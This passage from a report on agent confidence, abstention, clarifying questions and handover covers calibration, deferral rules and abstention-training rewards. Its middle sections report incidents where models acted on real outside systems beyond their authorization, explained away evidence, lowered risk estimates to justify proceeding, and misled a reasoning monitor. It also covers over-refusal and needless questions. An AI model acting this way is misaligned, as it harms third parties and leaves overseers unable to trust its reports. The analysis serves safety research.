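An agent may take dozens of steps, and accurate confidence in each step doesn't show how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent does many ten-step tasks, is 95% sure of each step and is right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps right in only about 60% of tasks. If its errors all fall in the same few tasks, 95% of tasks could be free of errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors within real tasks are linked, so multiplying the confidence of each step can be misleading.

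In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining results from all stages of the tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared late. A company should therefore check calibration separately for early and late steps, especially if the deletion usually comes at the end.

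*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search, which return noisy information, systematically make agents overconfident. A confidence threshold chosen for an agent without web search may therefore be too low once the agent can search.

### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. Suppose that 360 of the agent's top 400 cases are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 40 involve shared databases, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%. If the company reorganises and half of the agent's actions then involve shared databases, the overall rate rises to 3%, which is above the 2.3% bound even though the agent's error rate on each kind of case is unchanged.

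Salem and colleagues tested a change like this by altering the mix of easy and hard questions. The standard conformal method then exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. The mathematics is still correct, but it assumes exchangeability, which no longer holds when the mix changes.

New kinds of case can also make the confidence ranking less reliable. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on corrupted photographs and a cancer detector on images from a hospital that hadn't supplied its training data. The gap between the accuracy they measured and what a perfect ranking would achieve grew as the photographs became more corrupted, and it was also larger at the new hospital. Holding back on the lowest-confidence cases no longer removed enough of the errors.

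Agreement between samples doesn't solve this problem. "On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors" tested a score that combined agreement with stated confidence. The score's calibration error was about 18 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training then reduced both errors.

### Groups that are worse served

Holding back when unsure can make an agent more accurate overall but less accurate for some groups of people it serves. Suppose it handles 100 cases from one such group. It is confident and right on 30, confident and wrong on 40, and unsure but right on 30. If it acts on all of them, it is right 60% of the time. If it holds back whenever it is unsure, it is right on 30 of the 70 cases it acts on, or 43%.

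*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports patterns like this in image and text classifiers. One of its models detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have the condition but no tube, including those who haven't been diagnosed yet.

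Holding back improved average accuracy on all five datasets. But on a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more. On a language task, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them.

An agent can also disadvantage people by holding on their cases more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups. If holding means a two-week wait for a human reviewer, people in those groups will wait more often, even if the threshold is the same for everyone. This can happen without anyone intending it, but Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that someone can also deliberately lower a model's confidence for chosen groups.

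One remedy is to make the model similarly accurate for every group before letting it abstain. When Jones and colleagues trained models this way, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. But the method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

Another remedy is to set a threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues did this for questions of different difficulty, with a correction for testing several groups at once. In 500 trials, neither Qwen3-4B nor Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the 10% error limit. But Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 48%, and its error rate was only 1.8%, so it held back far more than the limit required. Small groups are particularly difficult because, with a 3% limit, the company can't approve a threshold unless at least 99 of the group's cases score above it, even if the agent makes no errors on them.

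### What to monitor after deployment

Coverage is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it can be measured without knowing the right answers. The agent in the table should act on about 40% of requests. If it acts on 55% of the next 1,000, the difference is far too large to be chance, and either the cases or the agent's confidence has changed. The company should also track coverage for each group and each kind of request, since a rise in one can offset a fall in another.

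Coverage can stay at 40% while errors increase, so someone also has to review a random sample of the agent's actions. A small sample can miss the increase. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, a sample of 50 actions still has a 22% chance of containing no errors. Waiting for complaints is worse, because a wrong deletion may go unnoticed for months. The company should also review some cases where the agent held back, to find out how often it would have been right.

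Rabanser describes a "suitability filter" that can give an earlier warning. It compares signals from the model's output on test cases and on new, unlabelled cases, and tests statistically whether accuracy has fallen too far. This works when the new cases produce different signals. It may miss a change in the right answer, for example if engineers who used "old" to mean "created first" start using it to mean "unused".

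The company also has to repeat the analysis when it changes the system. "Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge" notes that such a guarantee covers the complete system as tested. A new model, prompt or search tool can change both the agent's errors and its confidence scores, so the old threshold may no longer be safe.

If monitoring shows a problem, raising the threshold may not fix it, because the agent's most confident cases may now include many of its errors. For deletions and other actions that nobody can undo, sending every case to a person is safer until the company has enough new cases with known answers to redraw the curve.

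## Confirming the target, asking and handing over

An agent with a well-chosen threshold knows when it isn't sure enough to delete a database, but it still has to find out which database the engineer meant. Before any commit action, it can take up to five steps. It should identify the exact object, check that the request covers the planned action, and run one limited check on the fact it is least sure of. If doubt remains, it should ask a specific question, and if the answer doesn't resolve the doubt, hand the decision to someone else. The early steps mostly use the agent's own time and the later ones use other people's, so the agent should stop asking as soon as the doubt is gone.

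### Which object is meant

The agent should first turn a phrase such as "the old staging database" into a unique identifier. It lists every database that fits, and if there is only one, it puts that database's identifier in the command, because a name or search pattern might also match something else. This usually takes one or two read-only lookups. The list can still be incomplete, but an agent that finds two candidates has at least found the ambiguity before doing any damage.

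Ji and colleagues measured what happens when agents skip this step. For each of 69 task families, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction (2,208 in all), combining four levels of clarity about what the user wanted, four levels of certainty about the target and two levels of possible damage. The environment and the right action stayed the same within each family. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in five combinations of model and agent software, with confirmation prompts turned off. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

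The table shows how often the agents changed a wrong object in the runs where they acted.

| What the researchers varied | Clearest wording, or least possible damage | Vaguest wording, or most possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Clarity of intent | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| Possible damage | 37.3% | 37.6% |

Uncertainty about the target mattered most because an agent can't recover the missing information from the rest of the instruction. An agent can often work out a sensible operation when the user names a branch but is vague about what to do with it. But when the user wrote "delete the old one" and four branches fit, the agents tended to pick a plausible branch from the surrounding files and delete it.

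Possible damage doesn't indicate which object is right, so it could reduce these errors only by making the agents check more carefully or act less often, and they did neither. Ji and colleagues suggest that a warning about damage doesn't identify any missing fact, so the agent finds nothing to ask about. They tested only two levels of damage, a weaker test than the four levels of target certainty, but the result barely changed between the two in any of the five combinations.

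The agents chose the wrong target or went too far in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. A company that keeps confirmation prompts on should see fewer of these errors. Its staff can also prevent many of them by taking a few seconds to name the exact resource.

### Whether the request covers it

An agent can identify the right object and still do more to it than the user asked. Ji and colleagues found that agents went beyond the necessary scope in at most 38% of runs on tasks that changed a self-contained object, such as a branch or a build file. On tasks that changed deployment and traffic settings, which many services share, they did so in about 60% of runs. The agent should therefore look up what else depends on the target and check that the request covers the effects on those dependents too.

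Users often leave such limits unstated. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with incomplete instructions, found that agents rarely ask for clarification when a task's limits are unclear. It recommends that users state which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes require approval. Permission to read a report, for example, doesn't automatically include permission to open the records behind it. The recommendation is sensible, but *AM-Bench* didn't test whether following it helps.

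An agent that mistakes a real target for a fictional one can assume it has permission to act. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. None of the instructions listed the systems the models were allowed to access.

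Claude Opus 4.7 failed to complete its exercise on the intended target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name, and it made the same mistake in four separate runs. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the company's system.

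When researchers paused copies of the run and asked whether the model had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it didn't. A useful check should therefore require the agent to point to the words in the request, or in a written policy, that cover this particular object. The second question was leading, though, and Anthropic warns that the wording of such questions influenced the answers.

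Replaying the run with small changes gave better evidence. The model engaged with the real system in 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a registration record that showed the company was years old left this almost unchanged, at 67%, because the model had already identified the company as real. Telling the model that it lacked permission had a much larger effect. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

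### One bounded check

If the agent is still unsure of a fact, it should look it up. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent make one clear check, then either go ahead or hand over. This limit stops the agent from searching indefinitely. In the running example, the agent could look in the test job's settings to see which database the job writes to.

A check is useless if the agent explains away an unwelcome result. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as parts of a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems at only 1% of its steps. It described the results as simulated at 72% of the steps and didn't address whether they were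 real at the rest.

Part of this difference is reasonable, since only the model in the exercise had been told that it had no internet access. But its estimates also shifted to suit what it was doing. In one replay, a researcher asked for the probability that the target was real, and the model answered 5%. With the database payoffs, acting is no better than holding once the chance of being wrong reaches 5%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. When challenged after admitting some chance of harm, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

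More checking doesn't necessarily fix this. An internal Anthropic model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and still concluded it was using a replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real system, but the model itself had read only 31% of it that way.

An agent could guard against such bias by deciding before a check which result would make it stop. Developers could also have a fresh copy of the model read the result without the history of the task. This takes another model call, and the fresh copy may object to legitimate work because it lacks context. The copy should see the evidence but not the agent's argument for continuing. Anthropic tested a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning and found that the monitor would have missed the incident, because the reasoning convinced it that the systems were simulated.

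A reminder also works better when it comes just before the model acts. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near harmful actions and added a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, 55% when there was one step in between, and 40% when there were three. An agent that confirmed its target at the start of a long task should therefore confirm it again just before deleting anything.

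### Asking a specific question

Only the engineer knows what "old" meant, so the agent has to ask. A question such as "Can you clarify?" makes the engineer work out what the agent doesn't understand. A better message would be: "Two staging databases fit. The 2023 one may still receive nightly test data, and the 2025 one has been idle for four months. Which should I delete permanently?" The engineer can answer that in one word or reply that neither is right.

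Suppose the engineer will answer correctly and the interruption loses 0.2 points. Asking is worth 0.8 points, while deleting without asking is worth 20p − 19 on average, where p is the probability that the database is the right one. Deleting without asking is better only when p is above 99%, so being able to ask raises the threshold from 95% to 99%. If an undo window cuts the loss from a wrong deletion to 2 points, the agent should delete without asking when p is above about 93%.

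*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language model agents that made this comparison, weighing the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. The tasks were a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping. The method did at least as well as the best confidence thresholds that the researchers had tuned by hand for each task, and it beat them by up to 1.36 points on the paper's scale when questions took a lot of effort to answer.

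An agent can also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the benefit of asking now with that of acting and being corrected later. Its system completed more tasks with fewer questions than the alternatives tested. Correcting a draft email may take the user less effort than answering a question, but a permanent deletion can't be undone.

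The burden of asking questions depends on more than the number of interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds one penalty for how hard a question is to read and another for how little the answer is likely to help. The second penalty is 1 − v/10, where v is the question's expected usefulness out of 10, so a question rated 2 adds 0.8 and a question rated 10 adds nothing. Timing also matters because people take time to recover from an interruption, an effect measured in research reviewed in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

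Several tasks may also compete for the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that if an agent searches for an answer itself, the person stays free to help with other tasks. But asking lets the agent do independent work while it waits, which it can't do while searching. So if the engineer is at lunch, the agent might send its question about the databases immediately and spend the hour on something else.

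Too many requests can also make people careless. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may well have been fine, but people who almost always click "yes" are likely to read the next prompt less closely.

### How well agents ask

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) includes 495 runs with ambiguous instructions, in which agents should have asked a question before changing anything. They made a change first in 39% of these runs and asked without changing anything in 57%. On clear tasks, the rate of needless questions ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates count only questions that left the task unfinished, so they omit any that just slowed the agent down.

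The software around a model affects how often it asks questions. In Ji and colleagues' test, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32% of runs with OpenAI's Codex software, but in only 11% with OpenCode, where it often stopped after producing a plan or a rehearsal. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex software makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, although they didn't test this separately. The model also matters, since DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2% of runs.

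Agents often discover what they need to ask only after they have started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests how they handle this. It takes 300 database and software tasks that strong models could usually complete, with three to five pieces of information in each removed, obscured or contradicted. For example, a database question might ask for "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which supplies a missing piece only if asked about it. The agent can't realistically guess the answers, and it needs all of them to complete the task.

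The table gives the results for the database tasks in April 2026. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Completed with all information | Completed when it had to ask | Missing pieces it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
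| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

No model completed more than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues think models fall back on common engineering practice there, which gives them a plausible way to fill any gap. Database questions depend more on a company's own definitions, so a missing definition is easier to notice.

The models went wrong in different ways. The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Gemini asked broader questions, many of them irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

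To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score, the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. An agent that finds four of five missing pieces by asking 50 questions has found 80% of them, but only 8% of its questions were relevant, so it scores 14.5%. Asking everything at the start also works poorly. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't explore the database, the share of missing pieces it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent should therefore start with steps that change nothing and ask its questions as they come up, before the first commit action.

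Newer models do much better. On the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7% in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% there, up from 24% across both kinds of task in April, so changes in how the test was run probably explain some of the improvement.

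Completing these tasks also doesn't prove that a model asks sparingly, because every task requires questions, the simulated colleague answers immediately, and irrelevant questions don't lower the completion rate. A model that does well could still question an engineer unnecessarily when the request is clear, much as Claude Opus delayed a harmless request in Liu and colleagues' test by asking for an account number it didn't need.

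### Handing the decision over

If a question doesn't resolve the doubt, someone else may be better placed to decide. Research on learning to defer studies when a system should hand over a case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rule that decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. In general form, the agent should hand over when

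E[helper's loss | x] + c(x) < E[agent's loss | x],

where x is what the agent knows about the case, c(x) is the loss from consulting the helper, and E is the average over what might turn out to be true. If all errors are equally bad and consulting is free, the agent should simply hand over whenever the helper is more likely to be right.

In the database example, suppose that a wrong deletion is 20 points worse than a correct one, and leaving both databases alone is 1 point worse. If the agent is 90% sure which database to delete, acting has an expected loss of 2 points, so abstaining is better. Suppose also that the database administrator would pick the right one 98% of the time and that consulting them loses 0.2 points. Handing over then has an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 points, which is better than acting or abstaining. If the administrator were right only 96% of the time, handing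 over would have an expected loss of 1 point, the same as abstaining. These losses would be lower if the administrator could also decide to leave both databases alone.

The comparison depends on how well the helper can judge the case at hand. An administrator may know which database the test job uses but have no idea what the engineer meant by "old". An agent that hands over every case below some level of confidence ignores this, and may pass its hardest cases to someone who finds them just as hard.

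Training the agent and the handover rule together can also help, because the agent can then specialize in the cases the helper handles badly. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is always right about one of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on both groups does poorly on each, but it could do well on the group the expert finds harder if its training ignored the other. They expect the benefit to be largest when the model is small or training data are scarce.

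The information the agent passes on matters as much as whom it asks. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule so that the system chooses both a helper and what extra information to get for them, with a penalty for each. Suppose the administrator is right 90% of the time from the database names alone, but 98% of the time with the original ticket and the deployment script. If fetching the ticket and script adds 0.05 points to the loss, handing over with them has an expected loss of 0.65, compared with 2.2 without them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly want a handover to include what the agent tried, what it couldn't confirm and what the person has to decide.

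The formula assumes that the helper makes an independent judgement. If the administrator approves whichever database the agent recommends, the result is right only as often as the agent is, and the company has also paid for the administrator's time. The agent might do better to present the candidates and the evidence without recommending one.

An agent also needs a working way to hand over a task. In the incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times during a run in which it also acted on outside systems. Anthropic tested a working exit with its internal model by adding a command that let it end a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model lost its assigned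 target, the model used the command within four turns every time. From the later point where it was debating whether its surroundings were real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time, so an exit works best if the agent uses it early.

### Checks outside the model

Developers can enforce some of these steps with software that sits between the model and its tools. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the result informed abstention, a pause that blocks the next action, identifies the gap and leads to a way of resolving it. They distinguish three such gaps and built a check for each.

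| Gap | What is missing | What the agent should do | Check in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A detail that the tool requires | Ask for that detail | Block the call if a required field is empty |
| Verification | Confirmation of the system's state | Run one limited check, then continue or hand over | After the action, look up to five times for the expected change |
| Authority | Approval for a step with serious consequences | Describe the exact step and ask for approval | Have a separate model look for approval in the conversation |

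These checks don't fully protect against a wrong target. If a user asks for a bonus for Sarah and the agent guesses which of two Sarahs to pay, the employee field is filled in, so the first check allows the call. The verification check runs after the payment, so it can confirm that the money was sent but not that it went to the right person. The approval check offers more protection because the separate model doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't lead it to conclude that approval is unnecessary. The separate model would still have to detect that the user had approved a payment to a different Sarah.

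Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated requests about staff records and servers. The agent should have paused on 120 of them, because something was missing, and gone ahead on the other 24, because the user had clearly approved the action. They ran each model under three conditions: an instruction to be efficient, a prompt that advised caution, and a similar prompt combined with the software checks. The first number in each table cell is how often the agent paused when it should have, and the second is how often it went ahead when it should have.

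| Model | Told to be efficient | Cautious prompt | Prompt and software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
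| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

With the software checks, every model paused in about 90% of the cases where it should have. The improvement was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which had paused least often without them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining cases to agents that declined before calling a tool, which left the software nothing to block or record. If so, those cases are more a record-keeping problem than a safety problem.

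The second numbers are much less certain. They come from only 24 approved requests, so the difference between 83% and 92% is two requests. The full set of 144 requests was made by writing each of 24 situations in six ways, so the 24 approved requests probably come from only four situations. GPT-4o's fall from 19 completed requests to 1 is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may reflect how one model reacts to a few kinds of request.

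The software checks can only block an action or let it through, so they can't by themselves explain why GPT-4o then recovered from 1 completed request to 22. A likelier cause is that the researchers added an instruction to the prompt in this condition not to ask for confirmation again if the user had already given it. The scoring also changed, from a language model judging each run by the agent's final message in the other two conditions to a program that could examine the actual tool calls in this one. A fair test of the checks would use the same prompt and scoring with and without them.

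Software checks are still a sensible addition for deletions and payments, because they run regardless of the model's confidence or reasoning. Someone has to decide which fields each tool requires and which actions need approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian expect this to be manageable for a small set of tools but a serious burden for a company with hundreds. Such a company could start with its commit tools.

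## Training an agent to hold back

Checks outside the model can block a doubtful deletion, but they don't change what the model tries to do. Developers can also train a model to hold back, usually in one of two ways. They can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on requests paired with the responses they want, including examples of holding back. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most of this research uses factual questions, so acting means answering and holding back means saying "I don't know".

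### Fine-tuning on examples of declining

To write examples of declining to answer, a developer first has to find out what the model doesn't know. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) describes a common method called R-Tuning. The developer samples 256 of the model's answers to each training question. If none is right, they replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", then train the model on the edited data.

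Training a model to abstain can remove more right answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Before training, it got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong. After R-Tuning, it got 25.8% right and 39.5% wrong, so right answers fell by 14 points and errors by only 5. The method did much better when the model could read retrieved documents, cutting errors from 43.5% to 33.1% while right answers hardly changed.

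The labels are crude, since a question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts counts as known. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, argue that a single label per question gives the model only a vague signal of where its knowledge ends. The labels also go out of date as the model learns, because they describe it as it was before training. Training can also make a model decline too often. The R-Tuned Llama model declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems.

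Training an agent on more examples of refusals doesn't reliably make it refuse more often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before they answer. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the training examples, the agents refused 11%, 13% and 11% of test questions. They also mixed unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, an agent first trained on example searches refused 2% of the test questions, while one without that training refused 52%.

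### The three-way reward

Reinforcement learning usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so, as Ravikumar points out, it selects against declining just as benchmark grading does. The three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

m = p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

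This is above 0 when p is above Chow's threshold of λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for a penalty of 4.5.

Many of these studies use a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes a response more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning that it earns more than its group's average reward. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention and both earn −1, both advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn to prefer either. With the three-way reward, the abstention earns more than the wrong answer, so it becomes more likely. But when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and a group has more right answers than wrong ones, an abstention earns less than the average and becomes less likely.

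Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the trained Llama model's errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores -1 and abstaining scores r, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
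|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as it should. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that measure also scores abstentions as 0, so a user who fears errors more might well prefer the last row.

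### Rewards that adapt to the question

Some developers vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. This may change the threshold for abstaining, or it may only strengthen the agent's incentive to follow the same threshold.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from the three-way reward with a penalty of 1. For each training question, they calculate p̂, the share of the group's attempts that are right, and add s(1 − 2p̂) to the advantage of each abstention, where s is a strength they choose. With s = 1, each abstention's advantage rises by 0.6 if 20% of the group's attempts are right and falls by 0.6 if 80% are right.

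The added term is zero at 50%, where the three-way reward already switches from favouring abstention to favouring an answer, so TIAR strengthens the signal without moving the threshold. For example, in a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, it raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.63.

Pan and colleagues also tried putting the term into the reward. The threshold is still 50%, but the change raises the group average on hard questions, so the rare right answers stand out less. This version was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the plain three-way reward. TIAR itself beat the plain reward at abstention on only 17 of 31 test sets, in a single training run. With a strength of 0.3, both abstention and accuracy became much worse.

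AWA-RL, the method that Zhang, Fan and colleagues propose for search agents, does move the threshold. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns r, so an agent should answer when its chance of being right is above r. Before training, the researchers measure how often an agent that never learned to decline gets each question right. If that share is p₀, they set

r = 1 − p₀^γ,

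where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If the agent is still right with probability p₀, answering is better when p₀ + p₀^γ > 1. The threshold is 50% when γ is 1, 38% when it is 0.5 and about 25% when it is 0.2. Zhang, Fan and colleagues treat p₀^γ as the expected reward for answering, which would put the last threshold at only 3%. But γ doesn't change what a right answer earns, so the expected reward is p₀.

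AWA-RL also adjusts r during training. It lowers r if the agent refuses a larger share of a batch of questions than expected, and raises r if the agent refuses a smaller share. Suppose r is 0.17 for some question, and the agent refuses 60% of a batch when the expected share was 20%. The method then lowers r to −0.42, which makes any answer better than refusing.

| Training reward | What the developer adjusts | Threshold |
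|---|---|---|
| Three-way reward | Penalty λ | 50% at 1, 82% at 4.5, 95% at 19 |
| TIAR | Strength s | 50% at any strength |
| AWA-RL | Courage γ | 50% at 1, 38% at 0.5, 25% at 0.2, before the batch adjustment |

With γ at 0.2, an agent that had first studied example searches was right on 66% of the questions it answered, up from 56% without a reward for declining. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%. With a fixed reward of 0.2 for declining, the agent was similarly reliable but answered only 49% of all questions correctly.

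A fixed reward for declining worked badly for agents that started from scratch. With a reward of 0.05, an agent should answer whenever it is more than 5% likely to be right, but the trained agent refused 99.9% of the test questions. The same training without that reward produced an agent that got 49% of them right.

### How a model can fall silent

A reward with a sensible threshold can therefore still produce a model that almost never answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, give a mathematical account of how this happens with the three-way reward. In their basic model, the policy first decides whether to answer, and it answers with probability

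a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ).

Training changes a by pushing the number v up or down. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which Che and colleagues call the anchor. It is a factor β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. If v started at v₀, and m is the average reward for answering, the total push on v for one question is

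a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the brackets is the reward gradient, the direction and strength of the reward's push. The second is the anchor's pull back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The distance v − v₀ grows as the model answers less often, but far too slowly to make up for the shrinking factor. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the distance less than doubles between an answer rate of 1% and one of 0.01%, while the factor becomes a hundred times smaller.

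The reward gradient fades because the model has to give answers to learn that they can earn reward, and a model that answers once in 10,000 attempts gets very little evidence of this. The anchor fades because the KL penalty for complete silence has a limit. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the divergence is at most about 2.1. With the usual values of β, from 0.001 to 0.05, the penalty is between 0.002 and 0.11 points, much less than the model would lose by frequently answering wrongly.

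A model can stop answering questions it can answer because the same parameters determine whether it answers easy and hard questions. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering earns −3.125 on average for a hard question and +0.725 for an easy one. Training on the hard questions therefore moves the shared parameters towards abstention much more strongly than training on the easy ones moves them towards answering. By the time the model stops answering the hard questions, it may have stopped answering the easy ones too, and the training signal that could reverse this has weakened.

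The training curve doesn't show the problem. In this example, a model that answers everything averages −2.355 per question, one that answers nothing scores 0, and a perfect one, which answers only the easy questions, scores 0.145. Answering nothing thus achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average reward rises towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watches only this average sees steady progress, so it is essential to track coverage too, particularly on questions the model can answer.

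The collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every training question loses points on average, so the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- Questions share the signal that decides whether to answer, and that signal has a limited range. If each question had its own separate setting, training would end close to Chow's rule.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training, and it prevents an answer from being scored.

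Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the models that the proofs cover. The first is common in models whose accuracy is below the level that the penalty requires. Che and colleagues argue that at least 33 of the 36 or so models first tested on AA-Omniscience would initially abstain more and more often if developers trained them on its scoring rule. The argument assumes that these models already abstain according to a sharp confidence threshold, which may not be true.

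Calculating the KL divergence in the other direction would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero. The model would keep answering at a low rate proportional to β. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, doesn't help because it fades in the same way as the usual KL penalty.

### How group normalization changes the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the model has come to abstain so often that a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer is right, its reward is 1, the group average is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, so its advantage is √7, or about 2.65. If the answer is wrong, its reward is −4.5, the average is −4.5/8 and the standard deviation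 is 4.5 × √7/8, so the 4.5 cancels out and the advantage is −√7.

In a group of G responses with a single answer, the advantage is +√(G − 1) if the answer is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. If the model is right with probability p, these average

(2p − 1) × √(G − 1),

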